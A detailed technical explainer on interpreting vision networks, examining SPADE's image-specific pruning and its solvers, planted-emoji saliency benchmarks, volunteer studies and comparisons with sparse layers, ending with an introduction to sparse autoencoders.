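Hamblin and colleagues preserved the activation of one neuron, whereas SPADE preserves the outputs of every neuron in every layer. A researcher can therefore use the same pruned network to visualise any neuron. The drawback is that SPADE also preserves responses to the rest of the photograph, including the background.

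### Why one photograph becomes thousands

The invented neuron with weights (2, 2, 1) for matchsticks, flames and texture shows why the copies are necessary. The matchstick photograph gives the inputs (3, 0, 1) and an activation of 7. If this were the only recorded input, the weights (0, 0, 7) would fit it perfectly with a single nonzero weight, but they would turn the neuron into a pure texture detector.

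Suppose a cropped copy shows less of the matchstick and more of the texture, with inputs (2, 0, 2). The dense neuron's activation on it is 6, but the weights (0, 0, 7) would give 14. Only a matchstick weight of 2 and a texture weight of 1 reproduce the dense neuron's activation on both copies. The flame weight can still be anything, because the flame input is zero in both.

Moakhar and colleagues give two reasons for the copies. The first, as in the example, is that the surviving weights should also work for images similar to the photograph. The second is that the programs that solve the pruning problem invert the matrix XXᵀ, which is possible only if X has at least as many independent columns as the layer has inputs. The final layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 inputs and gets one column from each copy, so it needs at least 2,048 copies. In their largest experiment, they made 10,240 copies of each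 photograph.

The matrix also has no inverse if an input, like the flame, is zero in every copy, however many copies there are. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022), which introduced the more accurate of SPADE's two solvers, deals with this by adding a small number to each entry on the matrix's diagonal.

For ResNet50, the program makes the copies by changing the photograph's brightness and hue and cropping it at random, sometimes to a fifth of its area. Such a crop can miss the object and change the network's top label. Moakhar and colleagues point out that the changed label does not affect the method, which never uses labels. However, a crop of the background still counts towards the error, so it helps protect weights that only matter for the background.

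### How the solver removes a weight

Finding the best sparse weights exactly is infeasible for layers of this size. Frantar and colleagues instead remove one weight at a time, always the one that adds the least error, and adjust the others after each removal. If H = XXᵀ, the cost of removing weight p and the adjustment to the remaining weights are

cost = wₚ² / [H⁻¹]ₚₚ

adjustment = −(wₚ / [H⁻¹]ₚₚ) × (column p of H⁻¹)

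The number [H⁻¹]ₚₚ is large when input p is usually close to zero or when the other inputs can replace it. Removing a weight therefore adds little error if the weight is small, its input is rarely active, or its input duplicates others. These formulas come from an older method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They are exact for the squared error of one layer but only approximate for the loss of a whole network, which is what Optimal Brain Surgeon applied them to.

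For the two matchstick copies, the costs are as follows.

| Weight removed first | Added squared error | Remaining weights after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flame | 0 | matchstick 2, texture 1 |
| Texture | 1.23 | matchstick 2.54, flame 2 |
| Matchstick | 12.8 | flame 2, texture 3.8 |

The solver removes the flame weight without adding error and leaves (2, 0, 1), the same weights that remained when we scored the inputs on the matchstick photograph. The pruned neuron's best input is (0.89, 0, 0.45). The dense and pruned neurons both have an activation of 2.24 on this input because it contains no flame. Starting from the flame photograph would instead leave (0, 2, 1) and produce a picture of a flame.

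In a real layer, the solver treats each neuron's row of weights separately, because removing a weight changes only that neuron's output. It records how much error each removal adds, then chooses the removals that add the least from across the whole layer, so some neurons lose far more weights than others. Removing the weight that adds the least error at each step does not guarantee the best final set, because a weight removed early might have been worth keeping once others had gone.

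### The surviving weights can change

If the sparsity limit allowed the invented neuron only one weight, the solver would next remove the texture weight and raise the matchstick weight from 2 to 2.54, a value not found in the dense neuron. Hamblin and colleagues required every surviving weight to keep its original value, but SPADE's objective has no such condition. A mask alone therefore can't describe the result, because it only lists which original weights to keep and which to set to zero.

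Deleting the texture weight and leaving the matchstick weight at 2 would give a squared error of 5 on the two copies, and the adjustment reduces this to 1.23. But it does so by using a weight that the original neuron does not have. The input that most activates the pruned neuron is now a pure matchstick, (1, 0, 0), which gives an activation of 2.54, compared with 2 in the dense neuron. The picture also no longer shows the texture, even though the texture contributes to the dense neuron's response to matchsticks.

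These changes are unlikely to be small. Frantar and Alistarh write in *SparseGPT* (2023) that adjustments of this kind change weights significantly, because the inputs to a layer are correlated. Moakhar and colleagues removed at least 95 per cent of the weights in some of ResNet50's final layers, so the remaining weights have to compensate for many removed ones. Moakhar and colleagues also suggest examining SPADE's masks to understand the network better. This could be useful, but applying such a mask to the original weights would give a different network from the one that produced the picture.

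*DD-CAM* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. For a convolutional network, it looks for a set of channels in the last convolutional layer that is enough to preserve the predicted label, but where removing any single channel would change the label. It sets all other channels to zero. However, it keeps or removes whole channels, so it cannot separate the facets of a polysemantic one.

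### Pruning the layers in parallel

SPADE prunes every layer against the inputs and outputs recorded from the dense model, so it can prune them in parallel. In the combined sparse model, however, each layer receives slightly different inputs from those it was fitted to, because the layers before it have changed too. The alternative is to prune the layers in order and fit each one to the outputs of the pruned layers before it, which lets later layers correct earlier errors.

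Moakhar and colleagues tried both parallel pruning and pruning the layers in order, using the faster of their two solvers. Parallel pruning gave slightly more accurate saliency maps, scoring 0.943 against 0.932 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is also more convenient because changing one layer's sparsity leaves the other layers' weights valid, whereas pruning in order would mean redoing every later layer.

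In the first version of their paper, Moakhar and colleagues reported that the pruned and dense versions of ResNet50 gave the same label 96.5 per cent of the time. They had first recalibrated batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using stored averages, to suit the pruned network. They add that SPADE does not require the two versions to agree, since nobody will use the pruned network to classify photographs. But if the labels for a photograph differ, a researcher has less reason to trust the pruned network as an explanation of the dense model's label.

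### Choosing how much to remove from each layer

The objective takes the sparsity s as given, so Moakhar and colleagues choose it for each layer, starting with the last. They try several levels between 0 and 99 per cent, keep the one that gives the best explanations, and move to the preceding layer. They tune the levels separately for each explanation method, on about 100 images, and then use the same levels for every photograph.

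This requires a way to score explanations. Their main method is a planted-patch test, in which they train the network to link a small emoji to a class. The emoji is then the known cause of the prediction, so a good saliency map should highlight it. They also tuned the sparsities without planted patches, by adding the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and measuring how quickly the network's confidence in its original label rose.

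The best sparsity levels for ResNet50 were generally low in the early layers and high in the late ones. Moakhar and colleagues suggest that neurons in late layers combine more features, so a single photograph needs a smaller share of their connections. In ConvNext, a more recent convolutional network, the middle layers had the highest sparsity. For ResNet50, raising the sparsity evenly from 0 in the first layer to 99 per cent in the last also improved on the dense model, though by less than the full search.

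In their study of how people interpret feature visualisations, they pruned only the last of ResNet50's four blocks of layers and set its sparsity to 99 per cent without tuning.

Tuning takes computing time and can reduce fidelity, because it selects the sparsity that gives the best-scoring explanations, which is not necessarily the one that keeps the pruned network closest to the dense model. Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge that the computing time may discourage some people from using SPADE.

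### An accurate solver and a fast one

The accurate solver is slow because each neuron loses different weights and therefore needs its own sequence of inverse matrices. Frantar and Alistarh designed the solver in *SparseGPT* for language models with over 100 billion weights. It shares one sequence among all the neurons in a layer. It processes the inputs from left to right and, when it removes a weight, adjusts only the weights to the right. It selects which weights to remove for 128 inputs at a time, so it can take earlier adjustments into account. For a layer with d neurons and d inputs, the computation grows with d³ instead of d⁴.

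The drawback is that fewer weights can be adjusted to make up for a removal. In the invented neuron, texture is the last input, so it has no weights to its right to adjust. If only one weight could stay, the fast solver would leave (2, 0, 0) with an error of 5, while the accurate one would leave (2.54, 0, 0) with an error of 1.23.

Moakhar and colleagues timed three versions of SPADE on ResNet50, using one graphics card.

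| Version | Recording the layers | Pruning and saving | Total per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate solver | 41 s | 15 min 51 s | about 16½ min |
| Fast solver | 3 s | 20 s | 23 s |
| Fast solver, 25 photographs at once | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |

The fast solver makes it practical to study many photographs. Moakhar and colleagues used it on 21,121 ImageNet images, which took about 120 hours on a graphics card. However, it is more sensitive to the choice of sparsity, and the simple rule of raising sparsity evenly did not work well with it. On MobileNet, a much smaller network, the fast solver did not improve saliency maps, although the accurate solver did.

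### One sparse model for every photograph

An older approach makes a single sparse model and uses it for all photographs. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept all of ResNet-50 except its final layer, which combines 2,048 features into a score for each class. They replaced this layer with a sparse one, fitted by a method called the elastic net. In its simplest form, it minimises

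(1/2N) ‖Xᵀβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ ½(1 − α) ‖β‖₂² + α ‖β‖₁ ]

Here X holds the features of N training photographs, y holds the correct answers, β is the list of weights for one class, and β₀ is a constant. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty whose strength is λ. The ‖β‖₁ part of the penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The ‖β‖₂² part, the sum of their squares, makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. The number α sets the balance between these two parts. Wong and colleagues solved the problem for a series of λ values and chose the sparsest model whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

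Each ImageNet class then depended on only 20 to 30 features. Accuracy fell modestly, from 74.03 to 72.24 per cent, but the bigger issue is that the explanation now describes a different model. Wong and colleagues fitted the new layer's weights to the correct answers, rather than to the dense layer's outputs as SPADE does, so the new layer did not have to reach its decisions in the same way as the old one.

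The paper's own results suggest that the sparse layer does not make decisions in the same way as the dense layer it replaced. Using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, the sparse layer was 69.78 per cent accurate, and using only the remaining features, it was 10.84 per cent accurate. The dense layer's figures were 58.46 and 55.22 per cent. The original model spreads its decisions over many features, so a short list of the important ones accurately describes only the sparse replacement.

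Some findings from the sparse layer did carry over to the original. Using the sparse layer in a toxic-comment classifier, Wong and colleagues found that adding the word "christianity" to a toxic comment often made the model classify it as harmless. This happened 74.4 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2 per cent with the original.

A single sparse model also has to keep every facet that matters for any photograph, so the invented neuron would keep both its matchstick and flame weights, and the input that activates it most would still be a blend of the two. Wong and colleagues' method also leaves earlier layers unchanged, so it does not separate the facets of neurons in those layers.

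Fitting a single model takes less computing time than using SPADE only if there are enough photographs to explain. Wong and colleagues fitted theirs to ImageNet in about six hours, but Moakhar and colleagues needed 40 hours on their own hardware. In six hours, SPADE could process about 22 photographs with the accurate solver or 7,200 with the fast, batched one.

It is unclear whether pruning once for all inputs generally makes a network easier to explain. von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet by different amounts and found no significant relationship between pruning and an automated interpretability score. They doubted the score because some networks with extremely low accuracy scored well. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of ResNet-18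 made its saliency maps more faithful.

The results are clearer for language models that are sparse from the start of training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the surviving weights in such models can be explained individually, unlike weights in dense models. Again, these explanations apply to the sparse model. The 2025 paper connects a sparse model to an existing dense one by training "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other.

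### What SPADE leaves out

SPADE shows only the facet of a neuron that is in the photograph, so a researcher who never tries a photograph of a flame will not learn that the neuron responds to flames. Moakhar and colleagues suggest combining SPADE with clustering, which could supply photographs of different facets, as PURE and similar methods do. A photograph of both a matchstick and a flame would not separate the two facets, because both weights affect the neuron's output and the solver would tend to keep them.

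SPADE also does not trace the circuit behind a facet. The pruned network contains the connections that matter for the whole photograph, and many of them have nothing to do with the neuron being studied. Hamblin and colleagues could draw the computation behind one AlexNet channel because they kept only the 13 kernels that mattered most to it. To get a similar diagram from SPADE, a researcher would still have to work out which surviving connections lead to the neuron and how far their weights differ from the originals.

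## What pruning for a single image does to explanations: the SPADE experiments

Moakhar and colleagues tested SPADE on feature visualisations and saliency maps, and it improved both on average. Their evidence that it does so by separating a neuron's facets is weaker, and some of their results fit that explanation poorly.

### Different pictures of the same neuron

Moakhar and colleagues started with a toy problem in which each input is a point on a plane. Points inside either of two circles, one larger than the other, had the label 1, and all others had −1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, which labelled almost every point correctly. They then searched for the point that most excited its output neuron. Every search ended near the centre of the larger circle, so the pictures did not show that the neuron also responds to the smaller one. After they pruned the network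 for a point in the smaller circle, the search found that circle too.

They then looked at ResNet50's neuron for the class "lighter, igniter". The network had wrongly given this label to a photograph of a matchstick and to one of a spotlight. An ordinary feature visualisation of the neuron didn't help explain either mistake. When they pruned for the matchstick photograph, the visualisation showed a pattern of match heads, and when they pruned for the spotlight, it showed flames. The researchers suggest that the network wrongly treats match heads and flames as evidence of a lighter.

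This explanation is plausible, but the pictures alone don't establish it. A researcher could test it by adding flames to other photographs and checking whether the dense model's score for "lighter" rises. Moakhar and colleagues report no such test, and they chose these two examples to illustrate the method.

Another set of pictures is more convincing because Moakhar and colleagues knew the neuron's facets in advance. They trained ResNet50 to label photographs containing a small fish emoji as "albatross", so the albatross neuron had to respond to both the bird and the emoji. The dense model's picture, shown in the first version of their paper, is a mixture of natural and unnatural colours with few recognisable features. Pruning for an ordinary photograph of an albatross gave a picture of the bird's head and neck, while pruning for a photograph with the emoji gave a picture of the emoji. They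 also show pictures for three other classes with planted emojis.

However, the emoji is an unusual facet because the network learned it in a few extra passes through the data, after it had learned to recognise albatrosses. Facets that develop together throughout training may share more connections and be harder to separate.

### What 24 volunteers could learn from the pictures

Moakhar and colleagues also tested whether people could use SPADE's pictures to learn something true about the dense model. They took 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet50, without planted patches, had misclassified. For each photograph, they ran a saliency method called Score-CAM on the dense model for two classes, the correct one and the one the network chose. For each class, they cropped the photograph to the region that mattered most. They used only photographs where the two regions did not overlap.

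A volunteer saw the photograph, the two regions and a feature visualisation of the neuron for one of the two classes. The visualisation came either from the dense model or from a network that SPADE had pruned for that photograph. Without knowing the class, the volunteer had to choose the region that excites the neuron or decline to answer. There were 400 possible tasks, and 24 volunteers completed 746 ratings.

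| Volunteer's answer | Picture from the dense model | Picture from the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Same region as Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| The other region | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Same region as Score-CAM, among those who decided | 73.6% | 79.9% |

The study tests fidelity because the regions come from the dense model even when the picture comes from the pruned one. If pruning had produced a clean picture of something the dense model ignores, that picture should not have helped volunteers find the dense model's region. Moakhar and colleagues also used a fixed sparsity here, rather than choosing the setting that gave the best pictures.

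Score-CAM is itself a saliency method, not ground truth, and can select the wrong region. When it does, volunteers score higher for agreeing with its mistake. Moakhar and colleagues changed their wording to reflect this. The first version of the paper counts "correct" and "incorrect" attributions, while the final version counts answers that agree or disagree with Score-CAM. The task is also fairly easy, since the picture only has to look more like one region than the other, and a random guess will agree with Score-CAM half the time.

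More than half of the improvement came from volunteers answering more often. If they had answered as often as they did with SPADE's pictures, but only as accurately as with the dense model's, they would have agreed with Score-CAM 64.3 per cent of the time, which accounts for 7.6 of the 13.1 points. Greater accuracy accounts for the other 5.5, but the evidence for it is weaker. If each type of picture received about half of the ratings, the rise in accuracy from 73.6 to 79.9 per cent is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This calculation also assumes that the ratings were independent, although each volunteer gave about 31.

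The volunteers were more willing to answer with SPADE's pictures, which is still useful if those pictures are clearer. But SPADE makes each picture using the photograph that the volunteer is looking at, so the two probably look somewhat alike. This would not favour one region over the other, but it could make people more confident. A comparison with pictures from a network pruned for a different photograph would have helped.

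### Finding a planted patch

Saliency maps are difficult to grade because researchers usually don't know which pixels the network relied on. If they compare a map with a person's outline of the object, a map that correctly highlights the background will get a low score. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by training the network to respond to patches they had added, so they knew the cause of the prediction.

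Moakhar and colleagues used four emojis to make ResNet50 mislabel photographs. Two of them changed the label of any photograph, one to "bullfrog" and the other to "albatross". The third changed "wallet" to "orangutan", and the fourth changed "red wolf" to "goose". For each emoji, they selected 400 training photographs, pasted the emoji at random positions with some noise and colour variation, and changed the labels. They then trained ResNet50 for six more passes through the data. It still classified 80.0 per cent of clean photographs correctly, and it gave the planted label to 73.2 per cent of photographs with an emoji.

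The SPADE experiments tested saliency maps only on photographs that the network classified correctly without the emoji but gave the planted label with it. A good map should therefore give the emoji's pixels the highest scores. The experiments measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pixel inside the emoji scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel outside it. A perfect map has an AUC of 100 per cent, and a random one has 50 per cent.

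The SPADE experiments tested ten saliency methods on 111 photographs. The simplest, called Saliency, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back from the output through the layers, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. LIME hides parts of the photograph and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. Occlusion hides one rectangle of the photograph at a time and records how the network's confidence changes. The last column of the table shows the results for the network of Wong and colleagues, who replaced the final layer with one sparse layer used for all photographs.

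| Saliency method | Dense model | SPADE, accurate solver | SPADE, fast solver | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain derivative | 87.87 | 96.21 | 93.91 | 88.05 |
| LRP | 90.81 | 99.21 | 98.03 | 93.99 |
| Occlusion | 88.29 | 95.40 | 90.90 | 87.84 |
| LIME | 90.69 | 95.47 | 93.94 | 91.83 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 98.03 | 98.37 | 97.75 | 98.00 |
| Average of all ten | 91.01 | 96.55 | 94.34 | 91.50 |

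With the accurate solver, SPADE improved all ten methods. On average, they fell 3.45 points short of a perfect score with SPADE, compared with 8.99 without it. Guided Grad-CAM gained little, but it was already close to perfect. The method of Wong and colleagues gained only half a point on average.

The improvement also appeared in a much larger test, in which Moakhar and colleagues ran the fast solver with LRP on 21,121 photographs. The average AUC rose from 90.15 to 96.56, with gains of between 2.5 and 9.9 points for each of the four emojis.

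Results for other networks and datasets were more mixed. With the accurate solver, the average gain was 2.9 points for MobileNet and 2.6 for ConvNext. (The paper's text gives 3.99 for ConvNext, but its table gives 2.64.) Moakhar and colleagues also applied SPADE, with the sparsity levels they had tuned on ImageNet, to ResNet50 networks trained on photographs of food and of celebrities. The average gains were 11.8 and 8.1 points. On the celebrity photographs, however, LIME's score fell from 75.6 to 62.4.

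The first version of the paper, but not the final one, also used the pointing game, a stricter measure that counts a success only when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the emoji. With pruning, the average success rate rose from 81.5 to 88.3 per cent, but the rate fell slightly for LIME, Occlusion and Guided Backprop. For many purposes the AUC is more informative because it uses every pixel, but a researcher who looks only at the brightest spot on a map might not see an improvement with these three methods.

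These results call for some caution because Moakhar and colleagues tuned SPADE's sparsity to maximise the AUC on planted patches, and the dense model has no equivalent setting. They did tune on separate photographs. A simpler rule, which raises sparsity evenly from the first layer to the last, avoids this tuning. In an earlier run on 140 photographs, it scored 93.51, compared with 90.09 for the dense model and 95.78 for the tuned version, so about 60 per cent of the gain remains without tuning.

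An emoji is also an easy target because it is compact, brightly coloured and unlike anything else in the photograph. The evidence for a real class may be spread across the image, and Moakhar and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how well the test applies to such images. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses planted triggers for the same purpose and describes several ways to make them almost invisible. Testing SPADE with such triggers would show whether it can also find less obvious causes.

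### Adding and removing pixels

Moakhar and colleagues therefore also tested saliency maps on clean photographs, using two measures, insertion and deletion, that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. For insertion, a program starts with a blank image and adds the photograph's pixels, from the highest saliency score to the lowest. If the map is good, the network's confidence in its original label should rise quickly. For deletion, the program starts with the full photograph and removes pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the confidence fall quickly.

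Each score is the area under the confidence curve. In the notation of *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), slightly simplified, the insertion score is

Ins = Σₖ f(xₖ) Δₖ

Here xₖ is the image after step k, f(xₖ) is the network's confidence in the label, and Δₖ is the width of the step. A map that brings the confidence to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in four equal steps scores 0.825, while one that brings it to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.45. Moakhar and colleagues also divide the score by the confidence on the full photograph. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

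These measures test fidelity because Moakhar and colleagues use them to check which pixels drive the dense model's confidence, even when the map comes from a pruned network. Scoring each map with the network that produced it would have caused a further problem, because insertion and deletion curves from different models are not directly comparable unless the models' confidence scores have the same calibration (*Disentangling Visual Transformers*, 2025).

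The gains were smaller than in the planted-patch test. Moakhar and colleagues report results only for the fast solver.

| Saliency method | Insertion, dense model | Insertion, SPADE | Deletion, dense model | Deletion, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain derivative | 29.90 | 34.26 | 14.95 | 12.40 |
| Occlusion | 32.76 | 48.95 | 11.58 | 9.62 |
| LRP | 46.34 | 52.92 | 9.71 | 10.35 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53.90 | 51.67 | 10.16 | 9.92 |
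| LIME | 73.19 | 65.42 | 14.69 | 16.31 |
| Average of all ten | 44.18 | 47.20 | 10.62 | 9.82 |

The paper's text overstates the deletion result. It reports an average improvement of 9.80 points, but the figures in its table give 0.80. It also reports improvements for eight of the ten methods on both measures, but the table shows eight for insertion and seven for deletion.

Occlusion alone accounted for more than half of the average insertion gain, which would have been about 1.6 points without it instead of 3.0. LIME got worse on both measures with SPADE. LIME on the dense model had a higher insertion score than any map from SPADE, so judging by insertion alone, LIME without pruning is the better choice.

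LIME may do badly because it runs the network on photographs with parts hidden, while SPADE fits the pruned ResNet50 only to crops and colour changes of the original. The pruned network may therefore respond differently from the dense one when parts are missing. But Occlusion also hides parts of the photograph, and it gained more than any other method on the insertion metric, so this can't be the full explanation.

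On the dense model, the two measures also disagree about LIME, which was the best of the ten methods by insertion and the second worst by deletion. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, reports that such disagreements are common. Both measures use partly blank images unlike anything in the training data, and *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that this often makes poor maps look better than good ones. Researchers still use them; *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), for example, reports insertion and deletion alongside measures of how well a map locates the object, and treats neither as sufficient alone. A gain of 0.8 points in deletion is small enough that these problems could matter, whereas the planted-patch gains are larger and were measured against a known cause.

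### Pruning for the wrong photograph

Removing weights might make saliency maps cleaner however those weights are chosen. To check this, Moakhar and colleagues took the ResNet50 with the planted emojis and pruned it using photographs other than the one they wanted to explain. When they used a single photograph, they made altered copies of it as usual. They averaged the scores over the ten saliency methods and 100 test photographs.

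| Images used for pruning | Planted-patch AUC |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 90.1 |
| The photograph itself | 95.6 |
| Another photograph with the same emoji | 69.7 |
| Another photograph from the same class | 58.3 |
| A random photograph | 59.3 |
| 10,240 photographs with the same emoji | 69.4 |
| All training photographs from the same class | 56.0 |
| 10,240 random photographs | 56.0 |

Only pruning for the photograph itself improved the maps. After pruning for random photographs, many of the maps were little better than chance. This is good evidence that the improvement depends on the choice of photograph and not on sparsity alone.

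A comparison with an already sparse model supports the same conclusion. Moakhar and colleagues ran the planted-patch test with nine of the saliency methods on a ResNet50 trained to 98 per cent sparsity for all photographs. This model scored 89.4 on average, compared with 91.0 for the dense model and 96.3 for SPADE with the same nine methods.

The comparison between photographs seems to have put the other photographs at a disadvantage, because the sparsity levels suited pruning for the photograph being explained. Moakhar and colleagues do not report retuning the levels for each type of image, and elsewhere they write that they compute them once and use them for all examples. If they had retuned each row, the search could have chosen a sparsity of zero, which gives the dense model's score of about 90. The scores near 56 show that heavy pruning for the wrong images destroys the information that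 a saliency map needs, but not how well lighter pruning for those images could work.

This also makes it harder to interpret the score of 69.7 from pruning for another photograph with the same emoji. SPADE is supposed to keep the connections behind the facets in a photograph, so if the emoji's connections were enough, pruning for either photograph should have worked. Pruning for same-emoji photographs did about ten points better than pruning for random ones, so it probably kept some of the right connections. But it did far worse than not pruning at all, which suggests that at these sparsities SPADE keeps connections suited to one particular photograph and not to the facet in general.

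The choice of altered copies mattered much less. Moakhar and colleagues tried six combinations of cropping, colour changes, random noise and hiding parts of the photograph, and all six beat the dense model. Cropping with colour changes did best, at 95.6, and noise alone did worst, at 91.9.

### Pruning the late layers

Moakhar and colleagues also pruned one part of ResNet50 at a time to 99 per cent sparsity. Pruning only the last of its four blocks of layers raised the AUC from 90.3 to 95.6, about as much as the full method. The AUC fell to 68.1 with only the first block pruned, to 62.8 with only the second and to 57.4 with only the third.

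Such heavy pruning harms the early blocks, but light pruning may not. The tuned version of SPADE generally removes a much smaller share of their weights. The last block is far less sensitive, and any sparsity from 80 to 99.5 per cent gave good results there.

The useful pruning happens late in the network, which is consistent with Hamblin and colleagues' finding that subnetworks for two facets of an AlexNet channel shared most of their kernels in the first layer and diverged later. If early layers detect edges and simple textures found in nearly every photograph, there is little to remove from them.

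Pruning only the final layer, which turns features into class scores, barely changed the result (90.4). This may help explain why the method of Wong and colleagues, which also changes only that layer, improved the maps so little.

### Separated facets or less noise

The experiments show that pruning for a photograph often produces better explanations of it. Moakhar and colleagues suggest that SPADE works by resolving polysemantic neurons, but they write that "additional evidence is needed toward our conjecture."

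They also report evidence for a different mechanism. They added random noise to a photograph 100 times, computed the derivatives of the class score for each copy, and measured how similar the derivatives were. Over 100 photographs, the average cosine similarity was 0.736 in the dense model and 0.772 after pruning, so the derivatives had become slightly less sensitive to noise. Many saliency methods use these derivatives, so pruning could improve their maps even if every neuron had only one facet.

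The two mechanisms are compatible, since weights for facets absent from the image could be one source of the noise. But the saliency results don't distinguish between them. The planted-patch test measures whether a map finds the emoji, not whether pruning has separated it from the bird. The pictures of the albatross neuron are better evidence of separation, because noise reduction alone would not explain why they show a bird for one photograph and an emoji for another.

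Measuring SPADE's effect on different kinds of neuron would be a more direct test. If SPADE works by separating facets, it should help most with neurons that have several unrelated facets, such as those that PURE divides into clearly different groups, and least with neurons that have only one. Moakhar and colleagues did not make this comparison and leave open the possibility that SPADE favours some kinds of photograph over others.

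### Results since SPADE

Moakhar and colleagues published their code and the network with the planted emojis, so the main experiment is fairly easy to repeat, but independent replications are hard to find. The most direct follow-up is a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks* (Iofinova, 2026), which reprints the SPADE results and still describes the separation of facets as a conjecture.

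In her thesis, Iofinova also tested whether pruning can isolate the weights behind one skill or piece of knowledge in a language model. She tried to remove knowledge of Vienna from Phi-mini, a small language model. She found neurons that responded differently to questions about Vienna, used SPADE's solvers to identify their most important weights for those questions, and removed the direction defined by those weights from the neurons' weights. Using the accurate solver worked slightly better than choosing neurons without it. But every method that cut the model's accuracy on Vienna by more than half also ruined its answers to other questions.

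In another experiment, Iofinova trained Llama 2, a larger language model, to write database queries and then removed half of its weights, keeping those that mattered for that task. This hardly reduced the model's ability to learn a different skill. When she next trained it on school mathematics problems, it solved 34.9 per cent of them, compared with 36.5 per cent for a model she had pruned for mathematics from the start.

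Unlike SPADE, which prunes for one photograph, these experiments prune for large sets of text and use further training, which lets the remaining weights take over from the removed ones. They provide little evidence about whether SPADE's pictures are accurate, but they suggest that weights important for one concept often serve others too. Iofinova concludes that the suitability of SPADE and other pruning methods for finding circuits "may be limited".

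Moakhar and colleagues briefly tried SPADE on a language model, BERT, fine-tuned for two text-classification tasks. They pruned only its classification layer and used two measures of how well a saliency map identifies the important words. Three of the four results improved slightly and one got slightly worse.

Other recent work prunes a network once for all inputs, and the effect on explanations varies. *Smaller is Better* (2025) examined networks that recognise pedestrians and traffic signs. Some kinds of pruning gave clearer saliency maps for traffic signs, but pruning across the whole network at once left them noisy. In examples from *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, maps from one of the two saliency methods became sharper up to about 30 per cent sparsity and noisier at 50 to 70 per cent. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from language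 models and found that the faithfulness of explanations could fluctuate much more than accuracy. Explaining a pruned model may therefore not reveal how the original reached its answers, even if the pruned model still gets them right.

For vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* extracts a subnetwork for each class instead of each image. On one transformer, its method kept fewer than 10 per cent of the connections and recovered almost all of the classification accuracy. Its subnetworks were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from the best competing method. This is a stronger result than SPADE's for preserving a network's decisions, but high accuracy does not mean that a subnetwork makes any one neuron easier to understand.

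## Sparse autoencoders: re-expressing a whole layer in sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. It leaves the dense model's weights unchanged and uses the same learned set for all images, whereas SPADE produces a different pruned network for each image. If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, an SAE is the most direct response, because it can have many more features than the layer has neurons.

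### The encoder and the decoder

Let x be the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one position in an image. The encoder turns x into a list f, which holds the activation of each feature. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard form:

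f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with one weight for each neuron in the layer. Together, the columns form the dictionary. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of neurons.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no labels, so nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

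Suppose the invented neuron for matchsticks and flames, whose activation was 7 on both photographs, is in a layer with two other neurons. The three activations are (7, 24, 0) for the matchstick and (7, 0, 24) for the flame. A dictionary with one feature per neuron would rebuild the matchstick's activations perfectly, with two features active at 7 and 24 and a penalty of 31λ. A dictionary with a matchstick feature in the direction (0.28, 0.96, 0) would also rebuild them perfectly, with one feature active at 25 and a penalty of 25λ. Because its penalty is lower, training favours the matchstick feature and, for the same reason, a flame feature in the direction (0.28, 0, 0.96).

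This comparison requires each direction, a column of D, to have length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving f and doubling D. Stevens and colleagues therefore rescale the columns to length 1 after every training step.

The penalty also makes the active features too weak. With only the matchstick feature active, the loss is (25 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 25 − λ/2. At λ = 5 the feature's activation would be 22.5, and the neuron's rebuilt activation would be 6.3 instead of 7.

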